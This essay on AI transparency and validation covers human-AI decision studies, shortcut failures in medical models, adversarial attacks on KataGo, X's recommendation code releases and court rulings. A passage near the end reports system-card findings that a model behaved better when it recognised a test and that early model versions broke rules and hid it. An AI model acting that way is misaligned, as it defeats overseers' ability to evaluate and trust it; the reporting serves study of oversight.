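In over 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI. On pictures of birds, they were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

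This supports part of the performance argument. When the system is better than its user, the user's corrections usually do more harm than good, at least in the kinds of experiment that researchers have run. The implications for transparency are less clear. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to how well people did with it, and Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to pay less attention to explanations. But the experiments varied enormously, so an average near zero could hide explanations that helped in some and harmed in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on things such as the type of AI, but they had too few experiments to test this.

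Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative. Two years later, the same researchers covered newer systems, including language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the experiments, and had 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with generative AI again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

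This time, people gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where it explained its answers. This might mean that language models write more useful explanations than older methods did. However, the gains were also larger where the AI was better at the task than the people, and Bansal and colleagues had already shown that when the AI is usually right, an explanation will help even if it merely persuades people to agree. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped people do better than the AI alone.

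The researchers also call the finding exploratory. Experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in several ways at once, and the AI agents that read the papers may have made mistakes, though the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. When a language model explains its answer, it is usually just writing more text, which may misdescribe how it arrived at the answer. We therefore learn more from these experiments about persuasion and advice than about access to the learned algorithm.

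### Staff who overruled a readable rule

Participants in online experiments have little at stake and no experience of the task. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment with people who had experience and something at stake, the employees of a large multinational fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Sending too few loses sales, and sending too many leaves the store with unsold stock.

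The employees got recommendations from two systems, a rule they could understand and a model they could not interpret. Brown reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management that they were more likely to accept the model's advice and got worse results with the rule, although the two systems performed about equally well.

DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed developers, managers and the employees who made the decisions. They concluded that employees who could see how the rule worked looked for reasons it might be wrong in a particular case, and overestimated how well they understood the business. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. For example, an employee might see that the rule relied on recent sales, think of a reason last month was unusual, and change the number. Employees could not question the other model in this way because they could not see how it worked.

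This is close to what the performance argument predicts. The fashion employees were professionals making real decisions, and being able to read the algorithm, which was mostly right, led them to overrule it when they should have left it alone. This suggests a different problem from the one in the apartment experiment, where people who could see the model failed to overrule it when it was badly wrong.

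However, the two systems differed in more than readability. Colleagues whom the employees respected had helped develop and test the uninterpretable model, and the interviews suggested that employees trusted it partly for this reason. DeStefano and colleagues call this social proofing. People are also less willing to use an algorithm's advice if the algorithm seems too simple for the job, but seeming too complex reduces its influence only a little. So the employees may have been reacting to who had built each system, or to how sophisticated it looked. A cleaner test would give everyone the same model but show its workings to only some of them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did.

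If employees accept an opaque model because colleagues they trust have examined it (social proofing), those colleagues need enough access to examine it properly.

### Concepts inside a self-driving car

A self-driving car can make the right decision for a reason its driver would not guess. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built a system that shows the driver the reason, and tested it on a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described the system in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

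The car's planner is a neural network that turns camera and laser sensor data into an internal summary of the scene, then uses that summary to choose a path. The researchers inserted a second network, the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net, between these two steps. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained it on 130 million driving scenes labelled with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". CW-Net estimates which concepts apply to the scene, displays them to the driver, and passes them to the part of the planner that chooses the path.

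Unlike LIME's highlights, these concepts affect what the model does. Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final step acts only on the concepts, so if the display shows that the car is braking for a stopped vehicle, that concept caused the braking. Tomov, who works at Motional and is a senior author of the study, puts the loss in driving performance at less than 1 percent.

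The explanation still covers only part of the learned algorithm. The driver can see that the planner has classified something ahead as a stopped vehicle, but not why. Steerling-8B, the language model built around named concepts, has the same limitation.

Two of the road tests show how even a partial explanation can help. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which showed that the driver was wrong but not why the car was stopping. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

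The other test involved a cyclist. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display showed that the planner had not done so and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system had stopped the car at the last moment. After learning this, the driver took more care around the cyclist. Someone who judged the planner only by whether the car stopped would have been relying on the emergency brakes without knowing it.

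These tests used only one car and very few situations, so the researchers also ran studies online. In the preprint, they tested with 120 people whether explanations made them less likely to agree with a wrong account of why the car behaved as it did. For the published version, MIT News reports larger online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas. People who saw the explanations were significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

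Helping users predict a model better does not guarantee that they will make better decisions. The people who could see the two-feature apartment model were very good at predicting it, but still failed to correct its worst mistake. The cyclist test is encouraging because the driver changed behaviour, but a driver in traffic may have only a second or two to read a display. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) points out that nobody has yet shown that the insight comes early enough for people to intervene reliably.

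The planner was also an early experimental version with known gaps, which made it a good subject for the study because an explanation reveals more when a system makes many mistakes. If a planner went wrong once in a million miles, drivers would have far fewer mistakes to catch and might stop looking at the display.

Engineers, who don't have to react within seconds, can also use the display to find faults in the planner and fix them.

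### Lessons from AlphaZero

The driving planner with phantom vehicles is not superhuman, so chess is a better test of the claim that people cannot make use of a system stronger than they are. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether AlphaZero contained chess knowledge that the best human players lacked, and whether those players could learn it.

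AlphaZero's knowledge is in its weights, and nobody had labels for concepts that people had never thought of, so the researchers used the way the program chooses its moves. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations of a game and chooses some over others. Its neural network has particular internal activity at every position in these continuations. The researchers looked for a simple pattern in this activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones.

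Here is a made-up example in which the activity consists of only two numbers.

| Continuation | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Rejected | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 |

The first number is higher on the preferred continuation after both moves (0.9 against 0.3, then 0.7 against 0.2). The second number is lower after one move and higher after two, so it doesn't distinguish the continuations. The method would therefore pick the first number as a candidate concept. In the real network, a concept is a weighted combination of many numbers. The researchers found it with convex optimisation, a standard technique for problems in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. They favoured combinations that used as few numbers as possible.

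This produces many candidates, and some of them will be accidents of a few positions. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They trained another AI player, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, on positions that showed the concept. If the weaker player then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind, the concept was something that a student could learn.
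- **Novelty.** They compared the concept with the network's activity on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. If patterns from human games could reproduce it just as well, people probably knew it already.

The concepts that passed both filters had no names. To teach one, the researchers chose positions in which it was strongly present and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

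The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The version published in *PNAS*, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), reports that all four did better after studying the solutions than before.

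Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. It had only four players, and luck or a slightly easier second set of puzzles could explain some of their improvement. All four studied the solutions, so there was no untaught player to compare them with. Solving puzzles also doesn't show that a player will recognise the same idea in a real game. A larger study could include a second group that learns from ordinary AlphaZero games, to measure how much the extracted concepts add.

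Even so, the result counts against a strong version of the performance argument. The grandmasters were much weaker than the system, but they could still judge and use some of what they learned from it. This is easier in chess than in most subjects, because a player can check an unfamiliar move by working out what happens next. A doctor who learned a new pattern from a diagnostic system would have to wait for evidence from patients. A stronger player is also not always right, since even Go programs that beat every professional have turned out to have serious weaknesses.

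The grandmasters were shown chess positions and good moves, as chess students always have been. They never saw AlphaZero's weights or the patterns of activity that the researchers had found in the network. The researchers needed access to the inside of the network to choose which positions to show them. A developer who wanted doctors to learn from a diagnostic model could similarly search the model for patterns that doctors don't know, then show them patients who fit those patterns. Only the people preparing the lesson would need to see inside the model.

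## Failures of accurate systems and how they were found

A system's track record can substitute for knowledge of its algorithm only if the record is a good guide to what the system will do next. Researchers have documented several systems that scored very well but had serious faults. They found some of these faults by reading the model and others through better testing. The faults found through testing support the view that validation can replace transparency.

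Most of the medical cases use a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The ill patient has the higher score in three of the four possible ill-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

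### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

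Researchers found the reason in a different model, a set of readable rules trained on the same kind of data. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

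Ordinary testing would not have caught this. To use invented numbers, suppose 6 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent die without it. A model that predicts 6 percent matches the records, and testing it on more past patients confirms the prediction. If the hospital then sends 1,000 such patients home, 200 die instead of 60.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule too, although nobody had found it inside them. They knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar rules the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more intensive care and therefore looked safe to send home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

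Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than those of two black-box methods (0.846 and 0.849). In the model, asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these have the same cause as the asthma pattern and recommend investigating this before editing the model.

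This is the best example in favor of reading a model, although people read a different model from the one they were worried about. A developer who keeps a black box secret could still train a readable model on the same data and show it to doctors. That would expose misleading patterns in the data, but not faults found only in the black box.

### Hospital markings on X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They tested it on new X-rays from both places and on X-rays from Indiana.

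| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, using only the name of the hospital | 0.861 |

The last row explains the first. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of those from NIH. Anyone who ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861 without examining the lungs. The network could do this too, since a similar network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for over 99.9 percent of X-rays from these two sources. That second network relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

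Zech and colleagues checked this explanation by varying how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases from Mount Sinai, the first figure rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641. So the same change in the data made the model look better and work worse. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, which makes its figures imprecise.)

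Testing exposed this fault, and a hospital could have found it just by scoring each source separately. Finding the fault in a second X-ray case took more than that. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach of several published systems for detecting COVID-19. They trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from scientific papers and websites, and on X-rays of other patients from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from Spain.

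To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. Since such maps can mislead, they also swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The network's predicted odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

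They also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in any hospital. If more men than women are infected at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will keep some of its score at the new one without detecting the disease.

Models still learn similar shortcuts. *Study Warns AI Often Predicts Gene Mutations by Looking at Unrelated Traits* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) reports that cancer models with high headline accuracy may predict a mutation from another feature that often accompanies it, and become unreliable when the two don't occur together.

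### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes records software for many American hospitals, supplies a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's documents. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 38,500 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients.

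Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. This can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone.

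A later study of 77,000 patients points to a more basic problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection. The model had apparently learned to detect their suspicion, so its scores were no use to them as an early warning.

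The Michigan researchers had criticised the model as proprietary and opaque. Epic answered that its customers' administrators could see "the full mathematical formula and model inputs". Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model was a form of logistic regression, which is fairly easy to read. If Epic is right, hundreds of hospitals could have read the algorithm, yet its weakness became clear only when somebody measured it, which strongly supports validation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names the use of antibiotics as an input as a possible cause of the poor performance. A reader might have been suspicious of that input, but only testing showed how much of the score depended on late information.

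Epic's second version, released in 2022, adds together many decision trees. It is harder to interpret than the first but performs better. At four health systems, Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC fell only slightly when they excluded scores from after doctors first showed that they suspected sepsis. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that catches 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients the new version flags don't develop sepsis.

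The result of even a careful test depends on what the testers choose to count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version has an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per individual prediction. A model can also stay in use after a bad result is published. More than 100 organisations still ran the first version in August 2025.

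### Go programs that lose to a ring

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97 percent of games, even though KataGo was running at a setting well above the level of the best human players.

The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. Searching more positions helps KataGo a little. When it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

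Wang and colleagues found the weakness by having the opponent play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to its weights. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

Players had used and studied KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before. KataGo's weights were public all that time, which gave outsiders a copy to attack but did not by itself reveal the fault. The researchers looked inside the network only after finding the fault, and they found a few channels in one layer that responded very differently when a single stone broke the ring. This shows roughly where the mistake arises, but not how KataGo judges whether a ring is safe.

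KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original opponent soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this fix and two other fixes. In every row of the table, the winning attack is some form of the ring.

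| Attempted fix | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The fixes made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version 81 percent of the time at a low search setting but only 4 percent of the time at a higher one. But each repaired program could still lose to a slightly different ring, even when it could handle the attacks it had trained on. Testing the repairs only against known attacks would have missed this weakness.

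The Go case also weakens the premise that a weaker decision-maker can't recognise a stronger system's mistakes. No professional can beat KataGo in ordinary play, but novices can easily learn to defend against the ring, so an amateur watching the game could have seen that KataGo needed to defend.

### Which faults testing can find

A test exposes a shortcut when it includes cases where the shortcut and the right reason lead to different answers, and somebody knows which answer is right. The Indiana X-rays and the early sepsis scores were such cases, and the Go opponent found others by trial and error. The pneumonia records contained almost no such cases because asthma patients nearly always got intensive care, and creating more would have meant sending high-risk patients home.

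A doctor could still have tested the pneumonia network by entering the same patient with and without asthma and seeing that the predicted risk was lower with asthma. The later dataset had 46 inputs, so someone could check every input this way, and even all 1,035 pairs. This doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require access to the model and a person who knows enough medicine to see that the answer is wrong. That knowledge also made reading the rules worthwhile.

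Nobody can list a language model's inputs like this, so it matters more to know where to look. Researchers have two modest examples of finding problems this way. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers predicted from a model's bracket-counting circuit that it would have trouble with very long lists. In 2026, auditors used neurons to help discover hidden behaviours. A test with long lists would also have caught the first problem, if anyone had thought to run it. Both examples were research exercises, and finding a serious fault in a working chatbot that had passed its tests would be stronger evidence.

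These cases can't show how often either method succeeds, because a fault that both miss goes unreported. They do show that validation also requires some openness. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital had its scores and the patients' records, and Wang and colleagues could attack KataGo because they had a copy. A developer who offers validation as a substitute for transparency has to let outsiders run the model, or at least give them its outputs on cases the outsiders choose.

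## What developers have disclosed and what the law requires

Testing a model from outside, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis alarm, shows how well it works, while publishing the algorithm is supposed to show how it works. The social network X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published code from its recommendation system several times. These releases show fairly clearly which parts of such a system a company will disclose and which it will withhold.

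### Twitter's code in 2023

Twitter's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a coefficient that Twitter's staff choose, adds up the results, and puts posts with high totals near the top.

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its recommendation algorithm. Elon Musk, its owner, said that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". But Twitter held back the training data and the model's weights. *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* quotes the company's explanation that it did so to protect users' safety and privacy. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics,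 noted that key parameters were missing too. Robison (2023) reported in Fortune that some critics called the release "completely dishonest" (*Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*).

Outsiders still learned a good deal about Twitter's algorithm. One file gave replies a coefficient 27 times as large as the one for likes, or 150 times as large if the original post's author reacted to the reply. Negative feedback also had a high coefficient, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. The code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else.

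People at Twitter had made all these choices and written them down, so finding them required no reverse engineering. The release did not explain why the model predicted that a particular user would reply to a particular post.

### An audit of the code

X, formerly Twitter, updated the repository in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined that version, which has about 615,000 lines, in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code to either its source or something X had not released. They sorted the components into four classes.

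| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its settings | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped |
| II | The logic, but not the settings X actually uses | A factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III | That the code calls an outside service, and what comes back | The ranking model |
| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

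Suppose an X subscriber posts a reply, and the system considers showing it to someone who doesn't follow them. The audit shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. A ranking model that isn't part of the release then makes 15 predictions about it. The coefficients used to combine these predictions into a score are unknown, because all 30 in the code default to zero and X sets the real values elsewhere. If X uses the default multipliers, the system then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. An auditor can therefore calculate that these defaults reduce the score by about 44 percent, but can't calculate the original score.

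Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends. Several involve Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality. The release doesn't define these labels. Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but an auditor who ran the model again on the same post might get a different label. X would therefore also need to keep and share the original labels.

Grok can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, these labels do not affect recommendations. The audit could only partly check this claim. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts it, but the system can log how many posts of each kind a user saw, and services outside the release might use those logs.

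The checkmark's effect also became harder to assess. The system no longer applies the multipliers of 4 and 2, but the ranking model now uses the author's checkmark status as one of many inputs. Because outsiders cannot examine the model the way they could read the old rule, nobody can tell from the release whether paying for a checkmark still increases reach.

Published code can also mislead. X had left old code in the repository, with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. An auditor who didn't check whether that code was still in use would have reported on mechanisms X had abandoned. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

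### X's ranking system in 2026

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer based on Grok. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the repository's introduction, states that X removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning every input that engineers designed to help the model judge a post. Phoenix instead learns from records of what users liked, replied to and shared.

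Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz as saying that the old system scored posts by their actual likes and replies, while the new one uses Grok's predictions. This overstates the change, because the old system's 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. The larger difference is that engineers had chosen many of the old model's inputs, so readers could learn more from its code about what information it used.

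X left the coefficients out of the January release "for security reasons", though it had included them in the 2023 release. It also left out the training data and the trained model. "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model", Lazzaroni said.

X filled some of these gaps during the year. In May it added a small trained version of Phoenix that people can run on their own computers. According to *Phoenix*, the model's documentation, the live model is larger and trains continuously, whereas the public one is a snapshot. One document gives the snapshot two layers and another gives it four. Because X published the weights and not just a description of them, anyone can open the file and check which is right.

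On 13 August X released the coefficients, its filters and the code for training Phoenix, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The table applies four of the coefficients to two posts, using invented predictions for one user.

| Action | Coefficient | Chance for post A | Adds to A's score | Chance for post B | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 0.02 |
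| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.03% | −0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.097 | | 0.14 |

Post B scores higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. If B came from a stranger and A from an account the user follows, B's score would fall by a quarter to 0.105 but would still be higher than A's. This is useful for public debate about social media because it shows how strongly X favours posts that start conversations over posts that people merely like.

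The coefficients multiply the predicted chance that this particular user will act, not counts of what other users have done. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation the next day. Reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so the predicted chance of a report needs a large coefficient to have any effect.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with an AI's help, describes further adjustments. Each extra post by the same author loses part of its score, with the second keeping 62.5 percent and the third 43.75 percent. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where *n* is the number of the author's posts already ranked higher. A post with few views by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may also be lifted to around fifteenth place in the feed.

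X still withholds the weights of the live Phoenix model, Grok's prompts and the advertising auction, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code. X has also replaced some cutoffs for filtering posts with the dummy value 9.99. A reader can now calculate a post's score from Phoenix's predictions, but cannot obtain those predictions or find out what produced them. The August release therefore discloses nearly all of the human-written scoring formula but very little of the live model's learned algorithm.

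TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk had promised in July that X would publish its whole codebase and invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it. That check would matter more than the release of more files, because all the findings above depend on the published code matching the live system.

### Open weights and system cards

Unlike X, some developers of language models have published the weights of full-sized models, including Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). Outside researchers can switch off a neuron in these models and see what changes, and most of what they know about neurons in language models comes from this work. They can also correct one another, as when inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's measurement on 23 other models.

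Only the developer of a closed model can trace its internal computation. Anthropic's graph of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took from "Dallas" to "Austin" may be right, but outsiders can repeat the method only on other models.

Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release its training data, which can matter as much. Someone who found the asthma rule in a pneumonia model's weights would still need to know how hospitals had treated the patients in the records. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a developer that doesn't depend on selling access. But a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

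The leading closed laboratories instead publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. These mostly describe how the model behaved in tests, but some also cover its internals. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that when researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggested that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising a test.

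Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and tried to hide it. Features associated with concealment were active during these episodes. This activity is better evidence than the model's own account, since a model that hides its actions may also explain them falsely. But Anthropic sells the model and chose which episodes to include in the card. Readers can't examine the episodes it left out or test whether the features are labeled correctly.

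### The objections to full disclosure

In 2018 the philosopher Paul de Laat examined four objections to making algorithms fully public: people would game the algorithms, individuals would lose privacy, companies would lose their competitive advantage, and the public would gain little because sophisticated models are inherently opaque. The objections apply to different parts of a system, and X's releases give some idea of how strong each one is.

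The risk of gaming depends on what people would have to do to get a better result. If a lender reveals that it rewards paying bills on time, and applicants start doing so, the lender loses nothing. But if its model rewards something that only correlates with repayment, such as filling in the form without spelling mistakes, applicants can copy that without becoming safer borrowers. X's boost for small accounts looks easy to abuse, since a spammer could open many of them. Spammers who knew the precise cutoff in a spam filter could stay just within it.

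But in practice the objection did not justify hiding the coefficients. X published some in 2023, withheld them for security reasons in January 2026, and published them again in August. Secrecy didn't prevent attempts at gaming either. After the January release, users posted long threads on how to get more views, and John Thickstun of Cornell University told Engadget that "they can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released".

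Privacy is a strong reason not to publish records of what millions of people read and liked, but it is no reason to withhold a coefficient. It can also be a reason not to publish a model's weights, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

The objection about competition is weak for X, because a rival that copied the ranking code would still lack X's users and their posts. It is much stronger for a laboratory whose main product is a set of weights that were very expensive to train. The last objection, inherent opacity, applies only to the learned algorithm. Disclosing that algorithm may explain little, but that doesn't justify refusing to disclose it.

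De Laat concluded that, for now, only oversight bodies should get full transparency. This addresses the first three objections fairly well, since a regulator can keep secrets and has no reason to game the algorithm. It doesn't make the model easier to understand, but a regulator has time to study it and can hire specialists.

The European Union's Digital Services Act partly follows this approach for very large platforms. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, platforms must tell the public the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Regulators can require platforms to explain how those systems work, and approved researchers can get data that the public cannot. Although X was publishing code voluntarily, the European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the Act, including its failure to give researchers the required access to data.

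### Secrecy in court

The best-known American case about a secret algorithm is that of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge saw a report from the algorithm, COMPAS, that rated Loomis a high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the secrecy kept him from checking how COMPAS had reached its scores. Nobody needed to argue that the algorithm was also undecipherable.

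The company that made COMPAS refused to disclose how it weighed the answers to produce scores, which it considered a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers, which came largely from public records and from him. The court also decided that a score must not determine a sentence, and that reports to judges must carry written warnings, including one that the company keeps its method secret.

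By checking the answers, Loomis could have found errors such as a wrong date of birth or an arrest that wasn't his. But he still couldn't have seen how much his age or family history counted, so he couldn't argue that they counted too much. He lacked that information because a company owned it and the court did not make the company share it. The complexity of COMPAS was probably not the obstacle, since human experts had designed it.

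### The EU ruling on credit scores

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer asked for this information, Dun & Bradstreet resisted, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

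The court ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because most people could not use either. The court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

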